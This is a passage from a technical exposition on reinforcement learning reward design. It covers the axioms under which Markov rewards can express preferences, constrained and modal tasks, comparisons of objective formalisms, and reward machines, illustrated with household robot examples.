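He proposes two compromises. One resets the factors to 1 every so many steps. The other, which he calls historical discounting, makes each new factor a weighted average of the updated factor and the person's original weight. If the updated factor counts for 90%, Bob's factor goes from 1 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and eventually settles at 0.2 instead of approaching zero. But the reward for B on day 2 is then 1.2, so the robot cleans the bicycle on a day when its original plan favoured the fern. In a version of the work-and-play example where tastes change over the first ten days, this 90% setting gives the first day's planner 3.105 out of a possible 3.200, compared with 2.635 for forgetting the past entirely.

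### Four axioms about gambles

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to gambles over histories, such as a 30% chance that the robot repots the fern and a 70% chance that it cleans the bicycle. Completeness requires that any two gambles can be ranked, possibly as equally good, and transitivity rules out cycles in the ranking. Under independence, your choice between two gambles should stay the same if a coin toss might replace whichever one you choose with a fixed prize. Under continuity, for any three histories, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

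Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence by imagining that the coin has already landed but is still covered. If it shows heads, you get the fixed prize whatever you chose. If it shows tails, you get what you chose, so you should choose what you prefer.

Together, the four axioms let us represent preferences as numbers. We can assign the best history a utility of 1 and the worst 0. By continuity, any history in between is exactly as good as some gamble between those two, and its utility is the probability of the best history in that gamble. The utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if such a utility function exists, and that only its scale and zero point are arbitrary.

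The robot that keeps to its day-0 plan satisfies all four axioms, because it maximises the expected value of a number attached to each history. Bowling and colleagues point out that any utility function of this kind already yields a reward, namely the change in utility that each step brings:

r(t after h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

The trouble is that this reward can depend on everything in h.

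### A fifth axiom about time

To obtain a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add their axiom about time, which they call temporal γ-indifference. For any step t and any two histories g and h, it requires indifference between two gambles:

| | With probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) | With probability γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | t followed by g | h |
| Second gamble | t followed by h | g |

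If γ(t) is 1, both gambles are fair coin tosses, and the axiom says that it doesn't matter which of the two histories the step t delays. In general, setting the two expected utilities equal and rearranging gives

u(t followed by g) − u(t followed by h) = γ(t) · [u(g) − u(h)]

The axiom therefore makes a claim about how much better one history is than another, although it mentions only indifference between gambles.

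Alice and Bob's robot violates only this axiom. If a day t with no free hour comes first, the advantage of repotting the fern over doing nothing falls from 1 to 0.9, so γ(t) would need to be 0.9. But the advantage of cleaning the bicycle falls from 3 to 1.5, so γ(t) would also need to be 0.5. The fertiliser task violates the same axiom. If each observation includes the date, however, the robot can receive 0.9^k for repotting the fern on day k and 3 × 0.5^k for cleaning the bicycle, with γ(t) always equal to 1. All five axioms then hold, so whether preferences satisfy the fifth depends on what the history records.

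Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can reproduce preferences if and only if all five axioms hold. Their histories consist of observations and actions, so the theorem covers agents that never see the underlying state. The goals do not refer to any particular environment. One policy is considered at least as good as another if, from some point in time onwards, the histories it has produced so far are always at least as good as the other's.

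The discount can differ between transitions and take any value from 0 to 1. A constant value below 1 gives ordinary discounting, a constant value of 1 gives total or average reward, and a value of 0 can mark the end of an episode. Engineers usually pick one of these objectives for convenience, but under the theorem the preferences determine the discount, as well as the reward up to its scale. Bowling and colleagues also describe an efficient algorithm for constructing both. They credit a 2019 paper by Pitis with the insight that a fixed discount factor cannot capture every preference we might consider rational.

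### When a step multiplies the value of what follows

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from a simpler condition, memorylessness, which says that putting the same past in front of two futures never changes which future is better. They prove that preferences satisfy this condition and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if each transition t has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) such that

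u(t followed by h) = r(t) + m(t) · u(h)

The multiplier can be greater than 1. Suppose Alice can enter her plant in a flower show. Entering has a reward of −1 but doubles the value of whatever the plant does afterwards. If the future is worth 3 without the show, entering raises this to −1 + 2 × 3 = 5. If it is worth only 0.5, entering lowers it to 0. With a plain sum of rewards, entering would add the same amount to every future, so it would be worthwhile either always or never. These preferences are memoryless because entering increases the difference in value between two futures without changing which is better.

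Bowling and colleagues connect the two results. If γ(t) may be any number from 0 upwards, their five axioms are equivalent to the first four plus memorylessness. A plain sum of rewards corresponds to γ(t) = 1 everywhere. Their main theorem caps γ(t) at 1, which excludes Alice's preferences about the flower show, although these don't seem irrational. She could get round this by adding "entered" to the state and doubling the rewards there. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn people who infer rewards from behaviour that a reward without a multiplier may misdescribe an agent whose preferences are rational.

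Multipliers do not help Alice and Bob, because waiting three days reverses the order of the fern and the bicycle. A positive multiplier can change the size of the difference between two futures, but it cannot reverse their order.

### Goods that cannot be compared

Psychologists have found many ways in which people violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave in pursuit of a goal differs from how they would express the goal, and their theorem applies to goals that people can express rationally. The psychologists' findings therefore don't refute the theorem, but it remains open whether every reasonable goal satisfies the axioms.

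Completeness is the most open to challenge of the four axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues ask what common measure anyone could use to compare a walk on the beach with breakfast. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. If Alice were indifferent between the walk and the breakfast, a little extra jam would make her prefer the breakfast, but if she cannot compare them, she may still be unable to rank them after the jam is added.

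Bowling and colleagues acknowledge the difference and note that Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962. A choice made because some choice was unavoidable is poor evidence that one option was better. This weakens the defence of completeness that an agent has to do something and that whatever it does amounts to a ranking. The robot's equal weights hide the same difficulty. The scale of each person's utility is arbitrary, so multiplying all of Bob's numbers by ten would leave his preferences unchanged but make the bicycle win on day 3 as well. Harsanyi's theorem shows that weights exist, but Alice and Bob still have to decide how much of his satisfaction equals a given amount of hers.

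In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue that completeness fails for living things too, because evolution fills different niches with different organisms and there is no fact about whether grass or a grasshopper is the better solution. They also argue that drives such as hunger work as limits to stay within, which can violate independence. The first argument is convincing as a description of evolution, but completeness concerns the preferences of whoever holds a goal, and a grasshopper can rank two patches of grass without ranking itself against grass.

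Pitis has a different reservation about independence. People often judge an outcome by what could have happened instead, so he doubts that preferences between completed trajectories should satisfy independence without further assumptions. He therefore applies the axioms to prospects, which include the chances the agent faced. He disagrees with the other two theories, which start from trajectories or histories, about what the axioms should apply to, and a defence such as the covered coin does not settle that disagreement.

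### One priority above all others

Suppose the plant food is poisonous to Alice's cat, and Alice will not accept any increase in the risk of poisoning for the sake of more flowers. Her preferences violate continuity. She prefers flowers to no flowers, and no flowers to a poisoned cat, so continuity requires some gamble between flowers and a poisoned cat that she finds exactly as good as no flowers. There is no such gamble, because any chance of poisoning makes it worse than no flowers, and without that chance it is better.

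A penalty in the reward cannot, in general, express a strict priority for avoiding poisoning over getting flowers. If flowers are worth 1 and poisoning is worth −1,000, the robot will accept any risk of poisoning below one in a thousand to get the flowers, and a larger penalty only lowers that threshold. Philosophers call this kind of priority lexical, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary.

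*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) works out what replaces the single reward. It builds on Melvin Hausner's proof from the 1950s that preferences that satisfy the other three axioms still have a utility, but one made of several numbers compared in order. For one infinitely bad outcome, two numbers are enough. The first is the probability of avoiding that outcome, minus 1, and the second is the ordinary expected reward. The agent uses the second number only to break ties in the first.

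In their illustration, an agent can take four steps on a small map with risky squares. It goes right for a high reward when both sides are equally risky, but from a starting square where the left is safer, it goes left and gives up that reward. They prove that when each component is discounted, such problems still have a deterministic, memoryless policy that is optimal from every starting state, so the existence of simple optimal policies does not depend on continuity. Problems with spending limits lack this guarantee because they can also violate independence.

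Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals with no acceptable trade-off may be uncommon in practice. Almost everything a household robot does slightly changes the chance of an accident, so exact ties in safety would be rare and Alice's flowers would hardly ever affect the robot's choice. Most people who say that safety comes first probably mean that it has a very large weight, which continuity allows. Shakerinava and colleagues also note that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. If there are finitely many deterministic policies, there is a smallest difference in risk between any two that are not equally safe, and a large enough penalty for accidents makes even that difference outweigh any gain in flowers.

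### Which axioms should a goal satisfy?

Recent papers have adjusted the axioms one at a time. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the independence axiom only to randomness that comes from the environment. Many learning algorithms give the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random, which looks irrational if independence covers every gamble, because a mixture of two policies can then never be better than both. Under the narrower axiom, the bonus follows from the axioms.

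*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) keeps completeness, transitivity and dynamic consistency but lets preferences depend on a quantity that the agent carries forward and updates at each step. If one plan's continuation is at least as good as another's in every possible next state, given the updated quantity, the first plan must be at least as good now. Pitis's factors play the same role as this quantity for Alice and Bob.

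*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) also examines the fifth axiom, for agents that care about the whole probability distribution of their return. It shows that, given the first four axioms, the fifth holds exactly when the utility is "indifferent to γ", which roughly means that discounting two returns does not change which is preferred. A goal such as keeping a total within a range can fail this test, since discounting may move one total into the range and another out of it. The paper's method handles such goals by having the agent track the reward it has accumulated so far.

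Abel and Ho regard the choice of axioms as an open question. They separate the rules for combining rewards into a value from the rules that connect values to preferences, and suggest that researchers have arguably chosen the combining rules because they make values easy to compute. This explanation fits temporal γ-indifference better than it fits the other four axioms. Someone who violates transitivity has circular preferences, which most people would want to correct. Alice and Bob have made no comparable mistake, and a robot that serves both of them consistently must either violate temporal γ-indifference or keep track of the date.

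## Tasks with spending limits, risk limits and options that must stay open

Each morning the robot carries water from the kitchen to the plants. The fast route crosses the carpet. It leaves time to tend more plants and earns a reward of 10, but the robot spills some water on the way, which counts as a cost of 1. The slow route goes through the hall, earns a reward of 4 and has a cost of 0. Alice accepts some spills as long as the average cost is at most 0.5 per trip.

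If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its average reward is 4 + 6p and its average cost is p. The best policy within the limit takes each route half the time (p = 0.5), and its average reward is 7 per trip.

The obvious way to turn this task into a single reward is to subtract a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. The fast route is then worth 10 − λ, the slow route is worth 4, and a mixture is worth

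4 + (6 − λ)p

The robot does best by always taking the fast route if λ is below 6, and by always taking the slow route if λ is above 6. When λ is 6, every value of p gives 4, so the equal mixture ties with both pure routes, including the one that breaks Alice's limit. Neither a penalty nor any other Markov reward can make the mixture the only optimal policy, because the mixture chooses its route at random.

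The number 6 is still useful because it measures how much reward each extra unit of allowed cost adds. Raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, would raise the best average reward from 7 to 7.6. Some training methods search for this value automatically, raising λ when the cost is over the limit and lowering it when the cost is under. Here, the robot always crosses the carpet when λ is just below 6, which pushes λ up, and always goes round by the hall when λ is just above 6, which pushes it back down. Over training, the robot uses each route about half the time, but its final policy uses only one. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, writes that penalty methods often oscillate or satisfy limits only weakly. He is introducing rival algorithms, but the problem he describes occurs even in this example with two routes.

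### A limit on every run

Agnihotri's definition of problems with spending limits requires the long-run average of the expected cost to stay below a threshold. This permits some odd behaviour. For example, a robot could satisfy the limit by tossing a coin on its first day to choose between a route that wets the carpet and one that doesn't, then keeping to that route for ever. Half the households with such a robot would have a wet carpet every morning.

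Suppose Alice instead allows at most five spills in each block of ten trips. A robot that tosses a coin before every trip breaks this rule in about 38% of blocks. Although the rule is stricter, it is easier to put into a reward. The designer adds the trip number and the spills so far to the state, and subtracts a penalty for each spill after the fifth. The fast route earns 6 more than the slow one, so with any penalty above 6 (and no discounting) the robot does best by taking the fast route exactly five times, for a total of 70. Every optimal policy therefore keeps to the limit, whatever order it takes the routes in.

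### When one reward can stand in for several

Skalse and Abate study the general case, in which the agent has several rewards and a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns. They find that a single Markov reward can produce the same ranking, with the states and discount factor unchanged, only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the returns. They require the whole ranking to match, not just the best policy.

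The proof uses visit counts, as the linear program for the fertiliser task does. If the rule depends only on the returns J₁ to Jₖ, two policies with the same returns must tie, however differently they behave. The value under the single reward is linear in the visit counts and cannot change while J₁ to Jₖ stay the same, so it must be a weighted sum of J₁ to Jₖ. Harsanyi's theorem about combining the preferences of people like Alice and Bob has the same form.

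Most other rules therefore fail, apart from special cases in which the rule has little work to do.

| Rule for ranking policies | Household example | When a Markov reward can reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Meet a threshold on one return, then maximise another | Limit the spills, then tend as many plants as possible | Every policy meets the threshold, none does, or both rewards rank all policies alike |
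| Maximise the smallest return | Help whichever of Alice and Bob is doing worse | The same return is the smallest under every policy |
| Count the returns that reach their thresholds | Satisfy as many people as possible | No threshold separates one policy from another |
| Maximise one return and use the next to break ties | Put the cat's safety before flowers | Every other reward ranks policies like the first, in exactly the reverse order, or not at all |

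Alice's limit on average cost follows the first rule. It ranks p = 0.5 highest, p = 0 lower, and p = 0.51 below both because it breaks the limit. Under a Markov reward, the value is linear in p, so it cannot rise and then fall.

The last row is consistent with the earlier observation by Shakerinava and colleagues that a large enough penalty can enforce a strict priority in a known, fixed environment, because that observation concerned deterministic policies. Skalse and Abate include randomised policies, whose risks can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so no finite penalty is large enough for every pair of policies.

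They conclude that Markov rewards can express almost none of the tasks in this class. This is true of the mathematical rules one could write down, but it is weak evidence of how often engineers need something other than a weighted sum.

### Minimum scores

If the designer only wants to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, a reward of −1 per spill with a pass mark of −0.5 per trip can express Alice's limit. But a single reward cannot combine this pass mark with the aim of tending as many plants as possible.

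Miura, who used two rewards with minimum scores to express the XOR task, also shows that such schemes can express a set of acceptable policies if and only if no unacceptable policy has visit counts that are a weighted average of those of acceptable policies. A set can fail this condition if it excludes policies that randomise. Suppose Alice wants the robot to commit to one of two routes, and doesn't mind which, so that she knows where she can leave her shoes. Always taking the same route is acceptable, but tossing a coin each morning to choose is not. On any reward, the coin-tossing policy's score lies between the scores of the two fixed routes, so it meets every minimum that they both meet, however many rewards are added.

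### Gambles and the reward already earned

Average reward also doesn't measure risk. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second has a higher average, 5.5, but a cautious person may prefer the first. Economists model this caution by applying a function that rises more slowly as the reward grows, such as the square root, to the total reward before averaging. The safe policy then scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66.

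If new rewards are to add up to the square root of the old total, the reward for a step must depend on what the robot has already earned. Suppose the robot takes the same step twice and earns 4 each time, without discounting. The first 4 raises the square root of the total from 0 to 2, but the second raises it only to 2.83. The new reward for that step would therefore have to be 2 the first time and 0.83 the second.

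Skalse and Abate prove that this difficulty is general. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, then one return is the other multiplied by a positive constant and shifted. This rules out the square root, logarithm, exponential and quadratic functions that economists use to model risk aversion. The proof uses the fact that, at these discount factors, a trajectory made of two kinds of step can give either kind any share of the total weight, much as a string of binary digits can represent any number between 0 and 1. If two rewards rank all of these trajectories in the same order, their returns must be related in this way.

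In a particular environment, most conceivable trajectories may be impossible. If only one path leads to each state, as in a tree, the state reveals everything that happened before it, so a designer can apply any function to the return. Skalse and Abate set this case aside because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would not carry over to other environments.

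The designer can get the same benefit with much less knowledge by adding a running total of the reward to the state. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* calls this total the agent's stock. In the example, the reward for a step that used to earn r becomes

√(stock + r) − √stock

A robot with a stock of 0 takes the certain 5, while one with a stock of 100 gambles because the average square root of its total is 10.27 with the gamble and 10.25 without it. The best action depends on the past only through the stock, although with discounting the agent must also allow for the time that has passed. Earlier methods tracked stock mainly to optimise measures of risk, and the paper extends the approach to other properties of the distribution of returns.

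### Options that must stay open

Some instructions concern what the agent could have done. Suppose the robot also waters plants in a conservatory. In one house the conservatory door opens from both sides, and in another it latches behind the robot. Alice tells the robot that it must always be able to get back to the kitchen. The robot goes into the conservatory, waters the plants and stays there all day. Its trajectory is the same in both houses, but it breaks the rule only where the door latches. A function that scores complete trajectories must give both runs the same score, so adding a running total or a longer memory does not help.

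Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for what is possible or necessary. The reward in a modal task depends on the state, the action and the transition function, which determines where each action can lead. They prove that in any one environment, an ordinary Markov reward can replace the modal one. In the house with the latch, for example, the replacement can be a large enough penalty for entering the conservatory. They call a task "vacuous" if one ordinary reward ranks the policies correctly whatever the transitions are. Any other modal task needs different ordinary rewards for different environments.

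The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, so its practical importance depends on whether designers know their environments. Skalse and Abate argue that writing the ordinary reward means listing every state from which the agent can return, and that reinforcement learning is largely meant to spare people this kind of work. In a house with one awkward door, the list is short. If the robot can see the latch, the designer can include the latch in the state and use one reward in both houses. The argument is stronger where nobody knows in advance which actions are irreversible.

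Skalse and Abate argue that telling a robot to stay out of states from which disaster could quickly follow may work better, when a simulator has errors, than telling it only to avoid the disaster itself. If the simulator makes a shelf look steadier than it is, a robot that keeps its distance has some margin for error. Telling the robot only to avoid bad outcomes might seem simpler, but it leaves out what could happen.

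They also outline a method for learning modal tasks. While the agent learns its main task, it uses the same experience to estimate how well it could do at a second task, such as getting back to the start. The method then multiplies the reward for the main task by a number that falls to zero when the agent can't get back.

That paper includes no tests of the method, and the household example suggests two difficulties. First, the agent's estimates are sure to become accurate only if it keeps trying every action, but once the conservatory door has latched, the robot can't try anything elsewhere until somebody carries it back. Second, multiplying by zero also cancels penalties, so a robot that loses 1 for every minute it takes would gain by shutting itself in.

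### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Alice's two kinds of limit differ in when the designer takes the average. Let G be the total of whatever the limit concerns, such as spills, and let f be a function that marks a total as within the limit or over it. A limit on every run applies f to each run first:

average of f(G)

A limit on average cost takes the average first:

f(average of G)

Subramani and colleagues include both forms among the 17 formalisms they compare. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of memoryless policies that the other can. They determine whether the first formalism can express the second for all 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself.

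Markov rewards rank near the bottom in expressive power. Reward machines, which change the reward as events occur, can express everything that Markov rewards can and more. A function that assigns an arbitrary number to each trajectory can express still more, including objectives based on long-run average reward or linear temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "always" and "eventually". Applying f to each trajectory's return is equally expressive, because a designer can choose rewards that give every trajectory a different return and then use f to convert each return into the desired number.

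A way of specifying tasks that is more expressive in one respect often has a weakness in another. A temporal logic formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so it cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, but it can require that the robot never break a pot in an endless run. A robot with any fixed daily chance of breaking a pot will almost certainly break one eventually, so the probability of success drops from 1 to 0 as soon as that chance rises above zero. A policy's value under a discounted Markov reward or a reward machine cannot jump in this way. Long-run average reward can jump, but it ignores differences between policies that appear only early in a run.

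Even a function from trajectories to numbers can't express some tasks. Suppose the robot will make a single trip, and the owner wants it to take the fast route with a probability of at least 0.5 but doesn't care how far above 0.5 it goes. To favour the fast route, the function must give it a higher number than the slow one. The expected number is then higher at a probability of 1 than at 0.5, although the owner considers them equally good. For a similar reason, the function can't express Alice's limit on average cost for a single trip. It can express that limit in an endless run, because the share of fast trips settles at p, the probability of taking the fast route, so the function can depend on p.

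A bonus for randomness can also produce rankings of policies that no function of trajectories can reproduce. More powerful formalisms assign a number to the whole probability distribution over trajectories, so they can express both the probability threshold and the bonus. However, when infinitely many mixtures are available, they cannot express some strict priorities, such as the cat's safety over flowers, because no assignment of a single number to each policy reproduces the ranking.

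Subramani and colleagues ask whether such goals are reasonable, since in an environment with finitely many trajectories they must violate the independence or continuity axiom. The objection is somewhat persuasive for a single household, where Alice might struggle to explain why tossing a coin to choose between two routes is better than taking either one. It is less persuasive for a regulator who limits a fleet's total emissions, because that limit applies to an actual sum over many vehicles.

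Subramani and colleagues did not study how hard the most powerful formalisms are to optimise, but their proofs suggest it may be difficult. One equivalence proof gives every trajectory its own return, which requires numbers of unlimited precision. Another uses one reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 800 rewards for an environment with 20 states and two actions. Skalse and Abate are more hopeful about rules that combine a few returns smoothly, because an agent can improve its policy by following the slope of the combined score. They give smooth approximations for several of the rules in the table above.

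The comparison would also change for policies with memory. Suppose one robot tosses a coin before every trip to choose its route, and another tosses a coin once and then alternates between the routes. Both robots make the same average number of visits to each place, so a formalism based on expected visits cannot distinguish them. But the alternating robot never has more than five spills in ten trips, while the other robot can, and a reward that depends on the spills so far can distinguish them.

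### When tuning the penalty is enough

These problems may still matter even if engineers can adjust penalty weights until the robot behaves well. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes reward design as this kind of trial and error, and the resulting behaviour as highly sensitive to mistakes in the reward.

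Tuning the penalty works well if a single option offers the right compromise. Suppose a third route earns 8 and costs 0.5. Any penalty λ between 4 and 8 makes it the sole optimum, so the engineer has plenty of room for error. But if the third route earns only 6, no penalty makes it the optimum, because it beats the fast route only if λ is above 8 and the slow route only if λ is below 4. If Alice forbids coin tosses, this route is the best one within her limit, but an engineer could try every penalty without finding it.

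With only the original two routes, setting λ slightly above 6 makes the robot keep to the limit but earn 4 instead of 7. That loss may be acceptable if safety matters far more than speed.

A bonus for randomness can recover the rest. At λ = 6 the two routes tie, so even a tiny bonus makes taking each route half the time the only optimum. Changing the penalty can meet other limits too. For example, with the usual entropy bonus at a weight of 1, a penalty of about 6.85 makes the robot take the fast route 30% of the time. The bonus gives the right optimum but doesn't rank the other policies correctly. At λ = 6, taking the fast route 60% of the time scores the same as taking it 40% of the time, though only 60% breaks Alice's limit. If training stops short of the optimum, the score doesn't show whether the robot is within the limit.

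Engineers could also skip the weights and fit a reward to people's comparisons of runs, but the same difficulty arises if the reward is a single number. When one run is faster and another safer, Drago and colleagues let the person answer that the two are incomparable, and they fit a reward with several components. They prove that no model meeting their requirements can have a convex loss, which would guarantee that any local minimum is the best fit. The engineer still has to choose among the compromises that the fitted reward allows.

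A penalty is enough on its own if it matches the actual harm. If a cleaner charges Alice 7 for each spill, the robot should always take the slow route, and she needs no separate limit. If she does want a limit, a penalty that enforces it has to be retuned whenever the other rewards change. For example, in a house where the fast route earns 14, the two routes tie at a penalty of 10. A robot with a penalty of 7, which was enough to keep the carpet dry in the first house, will take the fast route across the carpet every morning in this one.

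## A delivery task whose reward depends on earlier events

The designer turned Alice's limit of five spills in ten trips into an ordinary reward by adding the number of spills to the state. The same method works for tasks with stages. Suppose the robot earns a reward only if it fetches coffee from the kitchen and then takes it to Alice's office. The kitchen, the hall and the office lie in a row. The robot starts in the hall, moves one room at a time and fills its cup whenever it enters the kitchen. The run ends when it enters the office. The state is only the room the robot is in, so it does not include whether the cup is full.

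Compare two runs:

- hall, office
- hall, kitchen, hall, office

Both runs end with the same step from the hall into the office. Alice wants this step to earn 0 in the shorter run and 1 in the longer one, but a Markov reward must give it the same value in both.

Changing the other rewards doesn't help. If every arrival at the office earns 1, the robot goes straight there with an empty cup. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the designer adds a bonus for entering the kitchen. If the bonus is below 0.19, going straight to the office is still best. If it is above 0.19, the robot earns most by walking back and forth between the kitchen and the hall forever. At exactly 0.19, both plans tie with the correct one.

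The policy needs memory too. A robot that knows only which room it is in, and doesn't randomise, must turn the same way every time it is in the hall, so it either never delivers or arrives with an empty cup. Choosing at random in the hall helps a little. Under the reward Alice wants, the best a robot can do this way is a value of 0.39, by going to the kitchen about 70% of the time. A robot that remembers whether it has been to the kitchen gets 0.81.

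### Building a reward machine

A reward machine can provide this memory. It is a finite-state machine, which moves between a fixed number of internal states as events occur, and it issues a reward with each move. The coffee task needs two machine states, "empty" and "full". A labelling function turns rooms into events. It labels the kitchen "coffee" and the office "office", and gives the hall no label.

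| Machine state | Label of the room entered | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | coffee | Full | 0 |
| Empty | office | (run ends) | 0 |
| Full | coffee | Full | 0 |
| Full | office | (run ends) | 1 |
| Either | none | No change | 0 |

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, write such a table as two functions. If u is the machine state and L(s′) is the label of the state the agent enters, then

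next machine state = δᵤ(u, L(s′))

reward = δᵣ(u, L(s′))

The last step combines the machine with the environment in a product MDP, whose states are pairs such as (hall, empty) and (hall, full). The robot moves between rooms as before, and the machine state changes according to the table. The reward now depends only on the current pair and the next room, so it is Markov.

We compute the values by working backwards. At (hall, full), entering the office earns 1. The pair (kitchen, full) is one step earlier, so it is worth 0.9. At (hall, empty), going to the kitchen is worth 0.81 and going to the office is worth 0. The best policy in the product therefore goes to the kitchen at (hall, empty) and to the office at (hall, full), and it needs no memory beyond the current pair.

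### One remembered bit for the fertilisers

The same construction can express the fertiliser task, which no Markov reward could. In that task, the owner accepts only π12 and π21. The machine stores one bit, which records the fertiliser the robot used yesterday. The robot earns 1 on each shelf day when today's fertiliser differs from the stored one, and 0 otherwise. Both acceptable policies are then worth 4.74, and both unacceptable ones are worth 0.

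This is enough to separate the four original policies, but memory gives the robot new ones. It could use fertiliser 1 then 2 in one round, 2 then 1 in the next, and keep alternating between the two orders. This would ruin the owner's comparison, yet the robot would still receive 4.74. The designer can fix this by giving a reward of 1 each day, from the second day onward, that the fertiliser differs from the previous day's. This requires a third machine state for "nothing used yet". The two acceptable policies are then worth 9, the policy that keeps swapping is still worth 4.74, and the other two are worth 0. Memory that makes a task expressible can also make new kinds of cheating possible, so the designer has to check the reward against policies that use the memory.

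The instruction to keep moving in one direction across a grid works similarly. The machine stores the direction of the first move and penalises any move in another direction. It needs five states, one for the start and one for each of the four directions.

### Letting the agent see the machine

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) credits Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove with the first study of non-Markovian rewards, in 1996, and notes that early work already used finite-state machines to represent them. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and three colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018, along with a learning algorithm that uses their structure.

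Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues observe in *Reward Machines* (2020; journal version 2022) that reinforcement learning algorithms usually treat the reward function as a black box, although in most applications a person has written its code. The designer could show that code to the agent.

In the coffee task, suppose the robot moves from the hall into the office with an empty cup and earns nothing. An ordinary algorithm learns only that this step earned nothing. An algorithm with access to the table can also determine that the same step would have earned 1 with a full cup, and it updates its estimate for (hall, full) accordingly. The robot can therefore learn where to take coffee before it has carried any.

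Giving the agent a long record of the past is a poor substitute for a reward machine. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) tested a robot in an office on a 15 by 11 grid. The robot had to visit two rooms in order and then return to its starting point. Q-learning with a reward machine reached the best possible score, while Q-learning on positions alone stayed far below it. In a continuous version of the office, a neural network that received the last 100 states also did badly, although those states should have contained everything it needed. Corazza and colleagues had a similar result with a network that received the last 200 labels. Both networks had the information but had to learn which small part of it mattered.

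### What a finite machine cannot store

Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that reward machines have the expressive power of regular languages, the sets of sequences that a finite-state machine can recognise. They can express sequences, loops and conditions such as "if the cup is full, go to the office", but not unlimited counting. Suppose the robot must wash exactly as many cups as it has delivered. If there are never more than 20 dirty cups, 21 machine states are enough, but without a limit, no finite number is enough. *Pushdown* machines add a stack, a store that can grow without limit, and *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies them to rewards.

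Even with finite memory, the product can become large, because it has a state for every combination of environment state and machine state. If ten colleagues each want one coffee, in any order, the machine has to store who has already had one. That takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 machine states. In an office with 165 squares, the product then has 168,960 states.

Tasks that never end raise a different problem. Linear temporal logic can describe the coffee task as "eventually coffee, and after that eventually the office", and it can also require the robot to keep delivering coffee forever. A robot that stops after 100 deliveries violates this requirement completely. Yet if a delivery takes ten steps and the discount factor is 0.99, it still collects more than 99.99% of the return of a robot that never stops.

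Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, describes the usual approach to such tasks. Researchers translate the formula into an automaton, combine it with the environment in a product MDP, and then construct a reward that leads the agent to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. He writes that the existing methods with guarantees are impractical because it is unclear how to set their key parameters and they need a lot of data. He is arguing for a new algorithm, but the coffee example shows why the parameters matter. A discount factor that suits ten deliveries gives almost no weight to what happens after the hundredth.

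### Learning the machine from noisy rewards

So far the designer has supplied the machine. If the robot sees the labels and its rewards but not the machine, it can try to infer one. A common method starts with a one-state machine, the simplest guess, and lets the robot act. Whenever the reward differs from the machine's prediction, the method stores that run and searches for the smallest machine that reproduces all the stored runs. In the coffee task, the two runs at the start of this section rule out every one-state machine, because the label "office" earns 0 in one run and 1 in the other.

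This fails if the rewards are noisy. Suppose Alice's reward for a delivery varies between 0.9 and 1.1. Two runs with identical labels may then earn 0.95 and 1.04, and no deterministic machine can produce both rewards. If the runs differ in some irrelevant way, such as an extra visit to the kitchen, a machine can produce both, but only by using extra states to fit the noise.

Corazza and colleagues let each transition of the machine give a random reward. Their algorithm accepts a machine if every observed reward lies within a known distance ε of the expected reward for that transition. Only the expected rewards have to be right, because two machines with the same expected rewards have the same optimal policies. They prove that the algorithm converges to a machine with the right expected rewards, and therefore to an optimal policy, if the noise does not hide the differences between rewards.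 This condition would fail if black coffee earned between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, and white coffee earned between 0.1 and 0.2, with an average of 0.15. Every reward for white coffee could also be a reward for black, so the algorithm might never distinguish the two.

The experiments compared the new algorithm with two alternatives in a small mining game, where the agent must find equipment, dig up gold or platinum and take it to market. The first alternative, a method for noiseless machines, inferred ever larger machines until it ran out of time. The second repeated each surprising run 20 times and averaged the rewards, which worked, but more slowly than the new algorithm. In a farming game with many possible trajectories, the averaging method got stuck because the agent hardly ever saw the same run five times. All three methods did equally well in versions of the games without noise.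 The games are small and their noise is bounded, and the new algorithm needs to know the bound.

### Doing without hand-written labels

Someone also has to write the labelling function for a reward machine. In a simulator this may take one line of code, but a real robot would need a detector for every event that matters. Krug and Neider replace the labels with conditions on the raw state, such as "x is at least 5 and less than 6". Their most ambitious algorithm receives only the states, the rewards and the general form of the conditions, and has to find the number of machine states, the transitions and the numerical limits.

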